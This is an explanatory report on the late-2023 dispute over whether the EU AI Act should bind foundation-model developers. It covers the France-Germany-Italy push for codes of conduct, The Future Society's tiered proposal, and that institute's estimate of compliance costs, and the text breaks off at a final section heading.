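# The Future Society and the 2023 dispute over foundation model rules in the EU AI Act

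## What France, Germany and Italy proposed in November 2023

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. In November 2023, weeks before the last round of negotiation, France, Germany and Italy asked their partners to keep foundation models out of its binding rules and govern them through codes of conduct instead. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, such as GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on which companies can build many different applications. The three governments got part of what they wanted. The agreement of December 2023 kept binding duties for foundation models, but fewer than the European Parliament had asked for, and reserved the heaviest for the most capable models.

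The Future Society, a non-profit AI governance institute active in Brussels, argued for binding rules throughout and had published its own tiered proposal in September. Nicolas (Nick) Moës was then its director for European AI governance. He is an economist who had worked at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, and is now The Future Society's executive director, according to SCAI's biographical note *Nicolas Moes* (2025).

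### A law about uses

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI by use. It would ban a few applications, strictly regulate risky ones such as hiring tools, and leave most others nearly alone. An inspector can check a hiring tool for discrimination because the tool has one job, but this is harder to do for a model that can screen a CV, write code or draft a letter. The proposal had no rules for such models.

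The law firm Taylor Wessing traces how the member states' governments slowly added rules on general-purpose AI in the Council, whose presidency rotates among them every six months. The Slovenian presidency added an article under which general-purpose AI fell under the Act only once someone put it to a use that the Act covered. The French presidency then proposed certain duties for general-purpose AI that might end up in high-risk systems, and the Czech presidency went further. France had therefore presided over an early move towards the kind of rule it opposed in 2023.

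Parliament went furthest, adopting an Article 28b in June 2023 that put duties on every provider of a foundation model, whatever the model's eventual use. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) summarises the article as making providers account to the authorities for reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Providers of generative models would also have to disclose that a machine had produced the content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Foundation models did not automatically count as high-risk. The cost to developers was disputed, and The Future Society produced its own estimate.

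After Parliament's vote, the Act went into trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree on a single text. Politicians meet for the main rounds, and their staff hold technical meetings in between. The Council's presidency negotiates on behalf of all 27 governments, so it can offer only what enough of them will support.

### Tiers, and then no tiers

By October 2023 a compromise looked likely. Spain, which held the presidency, circulated a plan for the trilogue of 24 October that replaced uniform duties with a tiered approach, in which rules become stricter as a model's capability or expected risk rises. European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), an industry statement of the same day, describes three tiers. All foundation models would have some transparency duties, and "very capable" ones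 would have more. The presidency meant to identify the very capable models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The third tier covered general-purpose systems with very large numbers of users. Parliament's negotiators were ready to accept something like this in place of Article 28b's uniform duties.

The presidency turned the plan into a draft text on 5 November. According to Taylor Wessing, all providers would have to document what their models could and could not do, and prove that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) summarises the enforcement scheme that followed on 7 November. The Commission alone would investigate, and it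 could demand access to a model, order a provider to comply or impose sanctions. The negotiators still disagreed about who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself.

A larger dispute overtook this disagreement over details on 9 November, when governments in the Council's telecommunications working party opposed any rules on foundation models. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that Parliament's team walked out of a technical trilogue the next day because the presidency had no clear negotiating mandate. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, attended the meeting. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, he recalled giving the law a chance of "maybe 0% or 10%" as he left. By the following Wednesday,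 he again thought the odds were even.

### The non-paper

On 18 November the three governments circulated a non-paper, an informal position document, and the press had it within two days. In Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), they welcomed the Act as a whole. They wrote that it "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", because the inherent risks lie in applications. They therefore wanted to separate models from general-purpose AI systems, the finished products that people use, and to regulate the systems. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, explained that under this proposal the Act would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4.

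The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. The codes could follow the principles from the G7's Hiroshima process and Article 69 of the draft Act, which already dealt with voluntary codes. Developers would have to publish a model card describing each model's abilities and limits. Based on what the governments saw developers already doing, the card would cover the number of parameters, the intended use and limitations, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming (staged attacks to find weaknesses). The governments rejected a two-tier approach, so the same expectations would apply to all foundation models, regardless of size or country of origin.

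A European governance body could help write guidelines and could check the model cards. Companies would get an easy way to report a developer who broke the code, and the body would publish suspected violations. There would be no sanctions at first.

"Mandatory self-regulation" is close to a contradiction in terms, and "mandatory" can be read in at least two ways. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), a Reuters story, described commitments that are voluntary but bind the companies that sign up to them. The governments' own wording supports a stronger reading for one requirement. They called publishing model cards "the mandatory element of this self-regulation" and applied it to each foundation model, without mentioning signing up. On that reading, the law would require the model cards and leave the rest to the code.

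At first, the only penalty for a developer that published nothing would be publicity. That has some force, since a bank choosing between two models can insist on seeing a model card, and a rival has every reason to complain. Fines could come only much later. An observation period of unstated length had to pass, and breaches had to recur, be reported and go uncorrected. Officials would then analyse the failures and carry out an impact assessment, after which a sanction system "could" follow. Only breaches of the transparency requirements counted. A developer that published an accurate model card for a poorly tested model would, as far as one can tell from the text, have met the obligation.

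Voss objected, writing that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament was already asking for.

### Why regulate uses and not models

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French start-up Mistral AI, also made the governments' central argument. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, he compared a foundation model to the programming language C. People write malware in C, he argued, and we respond by banning malware and strengthening networks rather than regulating the language. Mensch saw a model as a more abstract tool for programming computers and argued that nothing in its behaviour justified treating it differently.

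Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, explained the argument in sworn testimony to a parliamentary inquiry (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). He said that a rule based on a model's power applies equally whether the model studies clouds for the weather service, helps a laboratory develop medicines or recommends cat videos. He did not object to very strict duties on risky uses, or on companies with huge numbers of users. If harm arises only at the point of use, rules on models do waste effort on many harmless cases.

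The presidency had proposed using training compute to separate the tiers. The European AI Forum objected that compute does not track capability or risk, that developers could easily get round a fixed threshold, and that legislators would have to keep updating it. It also called the evaluation of foundation models an unsolved question. The three governments presumably had these problems in mind when they opposed "un-tested norms", because a statute is slow to change and nobody yet knew what a good test looked like.

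Competitiveness was another reason, and probably the one that moved ministers most. American companies were far ahead in computing power, money, data and talent. Much of the cost of documentation and audits is the same for a large company as for a small one, so it would be a far heavier burden for Mistral, or the German start-up Aleph Alpha, than for Google. Europe might hold back its own developers just as they began to catch up, and become permanently dependent on foreign models. The German digital minister Volker Wissing told Reuters that "we need to regulate the applications and not the technology" if Europe wanted to play in the top league. Franziska Brantner, state secretary in the economy ministry, argued for balancing opportunity and risk in a field that no one had yet defined technically or legally.

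Exempting small developers would have been an obvious remedy, but according to Reuters, the three governments feared that customers would then trust European models less than the regulated American ones. This is a fair argument for giving all developers the same rules, and it applies equally if those rules are binding.

In a statement of 30 November, the German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 companies, sided with the three governments. It also pointed out that the companies that build on other people's models far outnumber the developers, and that many of them are small. Without good documentation from the developer, such a company pays for compliance work it may not be able to do and carries a liability it cannot manage. It may then buy from a large provider that offers to cover its legal risk, which would hurt the European developers whom the governments wanted to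 protect. The association therefore asked for clearly defined minimum requirements for model developers. Rules on applications work if the company at the end of the chain can find and repair a model's faults. Much of the dispute was about whether it can, and the association, though an ally of the three governments, doubted that it could do so without help.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Both firms had unusually good access to their governments. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) counted 12 meetings from June to November 2023 between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. The company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the cabinet's retreat in August. LobbyControl, a partner of the Observatory, obtained lobbying papers in which Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate only applications of AI models. Mistral, which had 22 employees,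 met the head of the Commission's digital department within about two months of its founding in April 2023, and dined with President Macron. Cédric O led its lobbying, although the French transparency authority had forbidden him to lobby his former colleagues in government.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, concludes that the two start-ups "tipped the scales". It has solid evidence that they had access to policymakers, but their influence is harder to establish. The argument was older than Mistral. An earlier report by the group cites minutes of a March 2023 meeting at which Microsoft urged the Commission to focus regulation on the risk of applications "and not on the technology". Ministers who wanted a national AI industry also had their own reasons to listen.

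Aleph Alpha did not always oppose rules on models either. It co-signed the European AI Forum's statement of 24 October, whose signatories said they did not oppose tiers as such. They proposed documentation and internal red-teaming for all foundation models, plus outside red-teaming and independent audits for models that their developers would not publish. These proposals went well beyond what the three governments asked for three and a half weeks later. After the December deal, Aleph Alpha (2023) said it supported "moderate" regulation and repeated its fear that rules stricter than those elsewhere would put European firms at a disadvantage.

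Mistral gives a similar account but does not flatly deny that it tried to block the rules. Cédric O testified that the company had expressed "scepticism" about regulating the technology itself. He said that he was not against regulation and wanted some of it tightened, especially for products that children use. He conceded that a rule based on a model's power was no problem for a company that had raised as much money as Mistral, but he worried about smaller newcomers. In 2023, however, he had warned that the Act could kill Mistral, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*.

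### Three governments and a majority

The Council adopts laws like the AI Act by qualified majority, which requires at least 55 percent of the member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47 percent of that population, so the other 24 states cannot reach 65 percent on their own. But under the EU treaty, a blocking minority must include at least four states. The three therefore needed one more government, even one as small as Malta's, to vote against or abstain. On 21 November, Table.Media predicted that statutory rules on foundation models would not get a qualified majority in the Council.

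Parliament could also refuse its consent, and the first reactions there were hostile. An unnamed parliamentary official said, "This is a declaration of war", in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

The Commission had meanwhile put forward a compromise dated 19 November. As Taylor Wessing describes it, the text replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", the term used in the final Act. It adopted the model cards and required them from all providers. It also kept a stricter tier for models that posed a "systemic risk", which regulators would at first gauge by computing power. Its codes of practice were voluntary documents that providers could use to show that they met their legal duties, whereas the three governments' codes of conduct would have replaced such duties. The text had no provision on sanctions.

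Negotiators discussed it on 21 November and did not agree, but it became the new basis for talks. They met again six days later and made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Parliament's side would accept a code of conduct if it came with basic information duties, and with binding rules on evaluation, testing and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. The Spanish presidency had drafted such rules three weeks earlier, but it replied that it would not go beyond codes of conduct. It then revised its compromise again for the member states' ambassadors to discuss on Friday 1 December. The final trilogue was set for Wednesday 6 December.

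## The Future Society's tiered proposal and the joint letters for binding rules

The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* came out on 27 September 2023, more than seven weeks before France, Germany and Italy circulated their non-paper. Nick Moës and his colleague Frank Ryan based the blueprint on two years of research into general-purpose AI (GPAI). Parliament's text at the time put duties on every provider of a foundation model, with a few more for generative models. Moës and Ryan wanted to grade such duties by risk.

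Moës and Ryan complained that most definitions lump together generative AI, foundation models and general-purpose AI (GPAI). They wanted the law to distinguish GPAI models, roughly what Parliament called foundation models, from the generative AI systems that companies build on them. The three governments used the same distinction in November to argue for leaving models to a code of conduct, whereas Moës and Ryan wanted duties for both models and systems, in different amounts.

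### Three tiers

The lowest tier covers generative AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots or image generators. The Future Society counted more than 400 providers of these. The middle tier, Type-I GPAI models, had about 14 providers, and the top tier, cutting-edge Type-II models, had about 10. Six companies made both types, so the two model tiers together covered only about 18 companies.

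Under the blueprint, Type-II providers would have to meet every listed requirement, Type-I providers some of them, and providers of generative AI systems fewer still. Moës and Ryan based these tiers on seven challenges that they found mostly in GPAI and generative AI, including generalisation (one model's ability to perform many tasks), misuse and the concentration of power. They argued that Type-II models pose the most severe challenges and generative AI systems the least.

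Corporate Europe Observatory quotes a Future Society report on "cutting-edge models", without giving its title, that lists two more risks, technical opacity and "corporate irresponsibility". The Future Society used the second term to mean that developers warn regulators of great dangers while racing each other to build more dangerous models. This criticism helps explain why the institute did not want to leave the rules to the companies.

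A model's tier depends on how general its capabilities are, which Moës and Ryan say predicts its risk quite well. They proposed using training compute to approximate generality, and updating that measure regularly until better ones exist. Their proposal also addresses enforcement, open-source models, combinations of models, and the value chain between a model's developer and the companies that build on it.

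### A model provider and a small developer

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The company knows this figure before it starts because it has to pay for the computing time. The measure appealed to Moës and Ryan in large part because developers already have the number and can predict it. Their summary of the blueprint gives no figure at which Type-II begins, but a run of this size would have been among the largest in the world in 2023, so we can assume that it falls in the top tier.

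The company then has to meet the full set of requirements. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, published the week of the UK's AI Safety Summit in early November, Moës said such companies talked about AI cyber weapons and major accidents, yet refused to set up a basic quality management system, checks on who their customers are, or policies for preventing major accidents. These were general criticisms, not a list of Type-II duties. He also wanted outsiders to examine the models and hoped that a new EU AI Office would bring a pool of independent researchers to do it.

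Suppose a six-person firm pays for access to this model and builds a tool for writing job advertisements. The firm hasn't trained a model, but it provides a generative AI system, so it is in the bottom tier with the 400 others and has the shortest list of duties. If it adds a feature that ranks applicants, the Act's rules on high-risk uses also apply to that feature.

If the ranking favours men because of patterns in the model's training data, the firm can filter the results or reword its instructions to the model, but it cannot inspect the data or retrain the model. The provider can also update the model at any time, which Moës says breaks procurement rules at many European companies. Under the three governments' plan, the firm would have had a model card and any commitments made in the code of conduct, while the blueprint would also have placed legal duties on the provider.

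Moës appealed to European companies' self-interest, telling them to "wake up". If the law did not regulate foundation models upstream, he said, liability would fall by default on the established European companies that used them. He thought this unfair, because the risk arises when the developer designs the model, and counterproductive, because downstream companies have no control over that design. He counted fewer than a dozen providers of very capable models, naming Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and "maybe Baidu", none of which is European. He said Mistral came nowhere near the larger players in products or sustained use.

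If he was right, the heaviest duties would at first have fallen entirely on foreign companies, which partly answers the governments' worry about European start-ups. But a European company that caught up would enter the top tier just as it became a serious competitor, probably with less money than the companies already there. The blueprint postpones the heaviest duties until a start-up has grown, which seems much better than imposing them on a firm of 22 people. Mistral's investors were presumably hoping for growth, though, so the postponed duties would still have mattered to them.

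### The letters of late November

Around 29 November, Euractiv published an open letter from researchers, think tanks and civil society organisations supporting the Spanish presidency's approach. The signatories presumably meant the tiered draft from early November, since by the time the letter appeared the presidency had told Parliament that it would not go beyond codes of conduct.

The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank that signed the letter, reproduced a passage in *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*. The signatories class the G7's code of conduct, the British and American AI safety institutes and the White House's executive order on AI as non-regulatory. They argue that Europe was in a unique position to enforce a general law on AI that included foundation models. They call the Spanish proposal a balanced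 approach that refined Parliament's position.

*Prominent Scholars and Organizations Back Spanish Approach for Managing AI Risks* (2023), a short notice on a website about the Act, gives more of their reasoning. They wanted AI developers to take responsibility for the technology's risks, argued that robust rules would support small and medium-sized businesses, and urged lawmakers to resist lobbying by large technology companies.

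On 26 November, the AI4People Institute, a Brussels spin-off of the science and democracy organisation Atomium, wrote to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz in *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023). The philosopher Luciano Floridi and Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini wrote the letter, and members of AI4People's network co-signed it. They argued that the three governments were delaying the Act, Davies (2023) reported in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*. They also warned that companies left to regulate themselves "may prioritise their profits over public safety and ethical concerns".

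In a statement introducing the letter, *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), AI4People accused the three governments of representing "non-European interests". American companies had lobbied for rules on applications only, but the start-ups with influence in Paris and Berlin were European, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, so the charge is at best partly right. AI4People and the Euractiv signatories both wanted binding rules, but AI4People backed Parliament's position, which put duties on all providers, while the Euractiv signatories backed the presidency's compromise.

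It is unconfirmed whether The Future Society signed either letter. The Euractiv letter and the blueprint both support tiers, but that is weak evidence of who wrote or signed the letter, because the presidency had also proposed tiers in October and Parliament's negotiators had been ready to accept them.

Six academics and digital policy specialists issued a further appeal, *A Public Statement on the EU AI Act* (Ghezzi, Köszegi et al.). None of them signed on behalf of The Future Society. They wrote that self-regulation had failed democratic societies in the early days of social media and would fail again with AI for the same reasons. They supported the Act as the Commission had proposed it and Parliament had supported it. This position is slightly muddled, because the Commission's proposal contained no rules on foundation models.

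Control AI, a campaign group, commissioned a YouGov poll in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. According to Davies, more than two-thirds of Europeans supported regulating foundation models, and more than 80 percent of the 1,000 respondents wanted the companies that create AI models to be legally liable for damage. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, listed "over 80%" of the public polled among the opponents of the three governments' position in its newsletter *Save the EU AI Act*. But the 80 percent figure in Davies's report was about liability, and a voter can want OpenAI to pay for damage without having a view on whether Brussels should audit its models.

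### Rules for uses or rules for models

Arthur Mensch of Mistral wrote, in a statement quoted by Willison, that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage". The industry associations agreed. DigitalEurope, whose members include Airbus, SAP, Apple and Google, published its *Joint statement* (2023) on 23 November. The Hindu's *Businesses, tech groups warn EU against over-regulating AI foundation models* reported that 32 European digital associations also signed it. The signatories asked lawmakers to keep the Act's original focus on high-risk uses, and supported the governments' move to limit the rules on foundation models to transparency. Four days later, DOT Europe and other associations objected to the direction of the proposals on models, including their "diverging and unclear scopes and definitions".

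Google's lobbying paper *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (October 2023) contains the most careful version of this argument. Google wrote that a model's safety and effect on fundamental rights depend on how it is used in a specific application, so the law should cover general-purpose systems only when someone deploys them for a high-risk purpose. It added that nobody had said clearly which risk the new tiers were meant to address, and that lawmakers could not draft proportionate requirements without knowing this.

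Moës had answered the non-paper's argument before it was written. He told The Innovator that a handful of developers make the decisions that make a model unsafe, such as those about its training data and whether it can help design bioweapons or manipulate children. In *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023), the Future of Life Institute pointed out that OpenAI already treats its models as products, since it charges for access to them. It argued that application developers can reduce factual mistakes but can't prevent bias in the training data from leading to discriminatory results. Because so many applications depend on one model, a fault in it spreads to all of them.

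The Institute compared the claim that only a model's uses matter to the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people". This is the weakest part of its case, since most people who open a chatbot want help with a letter or some code. The argument about faults is much stronger because it applies even when users mean no harm. A hospital that buys an AI medical assistant has no bad intention for the law to punish, and may be unable to find out why the assistant gets a dosage wrong.

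Rules on applications would still have a role. The Future of Life Institute accepted that application developers must deal with the risks of their particular use, and Moës and Ryan kept a tier for systems. Google's request that the risk be stated clearly was also fair, and the blueprint's seven challenges can be read as an attempt to do so.

DigitalEurope also cited the Commission's data to argue that a firm of 50 people could pay well over €300,000 to put a single AI-enabled product on the market. But that is the cost of complying with product rules, which DigitalEurope wanted to keep. The figure does not show that rules for the companies behind GPT-4 or Gemini would hurt a small firm. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 businesses, wanted rules on foundation models, so DigitalEurope could hardly speak for small companies as a whole.

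### Whether codes would be enough

The Future of Life Institute objected to codes of conduct mainly because companies can ignore them. It pointed out that the Commission could not stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving the EU's voluntary code against disinformation. Companies that stay in a code can also follow only the parts they like. The Institute was equally critical of model cards, which Google researchers had introduced in 2019 and which were already in wide use. Developers fill them in based on their own assessments, which nobody checks.

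Some of this overstates the case against the non-paper. The Institute wrote that codes offer no clear way of detecting breaches, but the three governments had proposed a reporting channel and a body that could check model cards. They also seem to have meant the cards to be compulsory, so a company could not have abandoned them as X abandoned its code. It could still have abandoned the other commitments, including everything about how safe the model actually was.

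Stanford University researchers provided some evidence of how much developers disclose when no law requires it by comparing existing models with the requirements in Parliament's draft. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes their finding that providers "rarely disclose adequate information regarding the data, compute, and deployment of their models". Many scored especially badly on copyrighted data and energy use. The study gives little reason to rely on companies' good will, though it cannot show what they would have done under a code that governments were watching.

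Moës told The Innovator that The Future Society began work on an industry code of conduct in 2022 and held workshops with technical staff from large technology companies. He came away convinced that the staff were sincerely worried, and that some were depressed or resigning over what they saw. He trusted the companies much less, and said that letting each of them assess its own safety behind closed doors was "like asking students to grade their own homework".

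Google accepted that foundation models benefit from risk assessment and mitigation, such as internal red-teaming, but it resisted compulsory testing by outsiders. It wrote that there were no settled standards for such tests, that too few people were qualified to run them, and that a tester who worked for several companies would learn the secrets of each. It preferred to disclose its methods rather than its results.

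These are real practical difficulties, and Moës's AI Office would have eased at least the last of them. He said officials were considering whether to reuse the experts the EU had gathered to help enforce the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Those experts had passed vetting and had no competing product to sell. The shortage of qualified people would have remained, and he called recruitment an open question for the office.

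### Measuring capability

DigitalEurope's sharpest objection to tiers was that the concept of a "very capable" or "high-impact" model "cannot be measured and is not future proof". If so, companies cannot know which rules apply to them.

Google, although a member of DigitalEurope, had taken a different view a month earlier. It wrote that if there had to be an extra tier, the law should define it by a model's performance in benchmark tests. In September it had told governments that regulation should focus on "the most capable foundation models" in high-risk uses, according to documents that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. This implies that Google thought the most capable models could be identified. But it acknowledged that benchmarks were "very nascent" and would need constant revision. DigitalEurope's claim is therefore defensible only if it means that nobody could measure capability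 well in 2023.

Moës and Ryan could accept that. They proposed compute because it was available and better measures were not. Their scheme therefore depends on compute tracking the generality of a model's capabilities and on generality tracking risk, and Google disputed both.

On the first link, Google conceded that larger training runs went with greater capability, but only if the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the data stay the same. In practice these keep changing, and small models such as LLaMA and Mistral 7B had performed surprisingly well. Google also cited LoRA, a technique for adapting a model with little compute. LoRA is a weak example, because it adjusts a model that someone has already trained in full. Distillation is a better one, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model picks up some of the large one's behaviour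 with a fraction of the compute. A threshold that counts only the small model's own training would not reflect what it gained from the large one.

On the second link, Google described two hypothetical models trained with the same amount of compute. One developer checks its data for bias and tests the model continuously, and the other does neither. Google argued that compute cannot measure safety because the two models are not equally safe. This is true, but Moës and Ryan were using compute to decide which developers must do the checking. Both developers would be in the same tier, so the one that had skipped the checks would have to start doing them.

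Google was more persuasive when it warned that a compute threshold would leave small but dangerous models outside the Act altogether. Under the blueprint, a small GPAI model would still fall into Type-I and carry some duties, so misclassifying a dangerous one would do less harm than Google suggested. But that model would escape the requirements that The Future Society thought necessary for dangerous models. Google's objection to counting users concerned the Spanish presidency's third tier and did not apply to the blueprint.

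Google compared its preferred method to crash tests, which examine how a car performs rather than how the factory built it. The comparison supports binding rules at least as well, because carmakers must pass crash tests by law before they sell a car in Europe, whereas Google wanted voluntary codes or similar forums to settle which tests to use and which models to cover. Google agreed that the tests for AI models were not ready. In the meantime, Moës and Ryan would have applied binding duties using a crude measure and improved it later, while Google would have waited for a good measure that its own experts helped write.

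Regulators have since kept compute as a measure, though it is crude. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the current European thresholds as 10^23 operations for presuming that a model is a GPAI model and the Act's own 10^25 for presuming that it has high-impact capabilities. The imaginary company, with its 1.2 × 10^25 operations, would exceed both. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute as a first filter, on the grounds that developers have been gaining capabilities through ever larger training runs and that many of those capabilities can also do harm. It recommends that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other metrics. Those metrics might also catch a distilled model that compute alone would miss.

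## The Future Society's estimate of what compliance would cost

The governments feared that rules on models would cost European start-ups too much, but neither side had offered much of an estimate for developers. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) appeared in December, just before the final trilogue. The institute estimated that Parliament's Article 28b would add costs equal to between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the total investment in building a GPAI model, for models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations.

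Negotiators were by then discussing much lighter texts, but The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b because it was the most "heavy-handed" version still under consideration. If developers could afford to comply with that version, they could presumably afford to comply with the others.

The institute estimated the size of the investment from public sources, such as the research group Epoch's data on machine learning and OpenAI's reported spending. To estimate the cost of compliance, it interviewed experts at AI companies and outside evaluators, and looked at what companies pay for similar checks on cars, medical devices and machinery. The table gives its results, with the compliance cost in euros calculated from its assumptions.

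| Training compute (operations) | Investment per model | Compliance bill | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €60.7 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234.5 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2.1 × 10^25) | €456.5 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,992.5 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The compliance cost rises by about 70 percent from the top row to the bottom, while the investment grows 33-fold. The low percentages therefore depend at least as much on what the institute counted as investment as on what it counted as compliance.

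### Rebuilding the 10^24 case

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on about 2.4 trillion tokens takes 10^24 operations. The Future Society knew of ten models from private companies at or above this level. They were built by six companies, none of them European: Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The first cost in the estimate is internal evaluation. The institute assumed that a company would need five extra staff for three months, in addition to the testers such companies already employ. Three would be operations or legal officers on €200,000 a year, and two would be red-teamers or research scientists on €424,906, the highest salary it found in an Anthropic job advertisement. Their pay for the three months comes to about €362,500. For larger models, the institute lengthened the work by a third for every tenfold increase in compute.

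The second item is an outside evaluation lasting one month. It has three parts:

- Ten expert-days at $3,000 each cost about €27,600.
- The evaluator's flat fee is €30,000. The institute based this on approval costs in other industries, which ran from €4,500 for low-voltage equipment to €55,000 for construction products.
- The developer assigns one and a half of its own staff to help the evaluators, at a cost of about €34,400.

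These add up to roughly €92,000. The institute expected one model in ten to fail and need a second evaluation, so it multiplied the sum by 1.1 to get €101,162. At 10^26 operations, it assumed a stricter three-month evaluation and a 90 percent chance of failing the first time, which raised the cost to €410,201.

The third item is technical documentation and a quality management system, at a flat €360,000, or 44 percent of the total. The figure comes from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which estimated that for high-risk AI systems, documentation would cost €20,000 to €30,000 and a quality management system about €330,000. The Future Society reasoned that a general-purpose model is more complicated but that Article 28b required less, and guessed that the two differences roughly cancel out.

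The total is €823,662. Adding this to the investment of €60,683,754 gives about €61.5 million, and the bill is 1.34 percent of that.

### What counts as investment

Staff costs make up about €41.4 million of the €60.7 million. The institute took OpenAI's staff costs for 2022, assumed that half the staff worked on GPT-4, and used the same sum for models of every size. This has little effect on the estimate for GPT-4, where most of the investment is hardware. But at 10^24 operations, staff make up two-thirds of the investment, and training a model that size does not require half of OpenAI's staff. For Mistral, which had 22 employees, €41.4 million would have been nearly €1.9 million per employee.

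Most of the rest is hardware, which the institute counted at its full purchase price. For GPT-4 it assumed 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips at $12,500 each, then scaled the cost down in proportion to compute. By this method, a 10^24 model needs about 1,160 chips costing €13.5 million, plus €5.8 million for networking and other equipment. After training, the company can reuse the chips for its next model.

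The Future Society defended this choice by arguing that capital is a developer's main constraint, and that cloud companies often lacked clusters large enough for a one-off run at this scale, so developers had to buy their own chips. It also described compliance as an investment that improves a company's reputation and helps it sell to other businesses. The estimate counted neither the resale value of the chips nor the lasting value of compliance.

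The argument is reasonable if the question is whether a company can enter the market. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) make much the same distinction in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They recommend the purchase price for judging barriers to entry and financial risk. They prefer the amortised cost for studying the economics of training and running models over a longer period. This measure charges each model only for the value its hardware loses while in use.

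Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the final training run cost only $40 million in amortised hardware and energy. They put the amortised hardware cost of the whole development, including experiments and failed attempts, at $90 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise separates the cost of a cluster from the cost of a run, and uses Epoch's figure of $41 million for GPT-4's run.

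OpenAI could have paid for GPT-4's compliance without much trouble, whichever measure is used. A bill of about $1.1 million is roughly 0.1 percent of the hardware's purchase price, a little over 1 percent of the amortised hardware cost for the whole project, and under 3 percent of the cost of the final training run alone.

Compliance would take a larger share of a smaller developer's spending. For example, a firm that trains a 10^24 model with €5 million of staff costs, and otherwise matches the institute's assumptions, would invest €24.3 million, and the same compliance bill would be about 3.3 percent of the total. If we also count only a tenth of the hardware cost, the share rises to about 10.5 percent. Chips lose a tenth of their value in just under four months at the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues use.

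This is somewhat unfair to the institute, because the firm in the example pays its compliance staff San Francisco salaries and everyone else European ones. The Future Society notes that San Francisco salaries are usually two to three times higher than those in the EU. Halving the compliance salaries brings the two shares down to about 2.5 and 8 percent. A start-up could probably manage 2.5 percent, but 8 percent would certainly be a noticeable expense.

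### What the bill leaves out

The institute priced only three of the duties in Article 28b. Developers also had to check their training data for bias and suitability, build in ways to measure energy use, register the model and keep its documentation available for ten years. Providers of generative models had to guard against illegal output as well as publish the copyright summary.

The Future Society left some duties out of its estimate because it wanted to count only the costs that the law would add. Developers already trained their models to filter harmful speech, for example, and efficient hardware pays for itself. This reasoning is weaker for the copyright summary. Stanford's researchers had found that many providers disclosed very little about copyrighted data, so the work would have been new for those companies.

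The institute also assumed that a model that fails its outside evaluation always passes a second one, and its estimate covers both evaluations but not the retraining between them. It leaves out the cost of delay too. If a developer has to hold back a finished model for even a month, the lost sales could easily exceed the evaluator's fee.

The institute said the market price of outside evaluation was unknown because academics and non-profits such as METR did most of this work. Its estimate assumed a mature market with routine procedures, like those for product audits, which did not exist in 2023. Ten expert-days also seems very little for a model that can write code, give medical advice and discuss chemistry. But raising that to 100 days, with a matching increase in staff support, only increases the share for a 10^24 FLOP model from 1.34 to about 2.3 percent.

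Some of the assumptions raise the estimate. The institute assigned the full cost of the quality management system to a single model, although a company could reuse much of the system for its next model.

The Future Society called the work preliminary and the calculations "back-of-the-envelope". It warned that Article 28b had no technical standards, that there were few data points and that the field was changing fast. A large error would matter much more for some developers than for others. If the true cost of compliance were ten times higher, it would be about 2.2 percent of the total for GPT-4, but nearly 12 percent for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, even when the investment figure includes OpenAI's payroll.

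### DigitalEurope's €300,000

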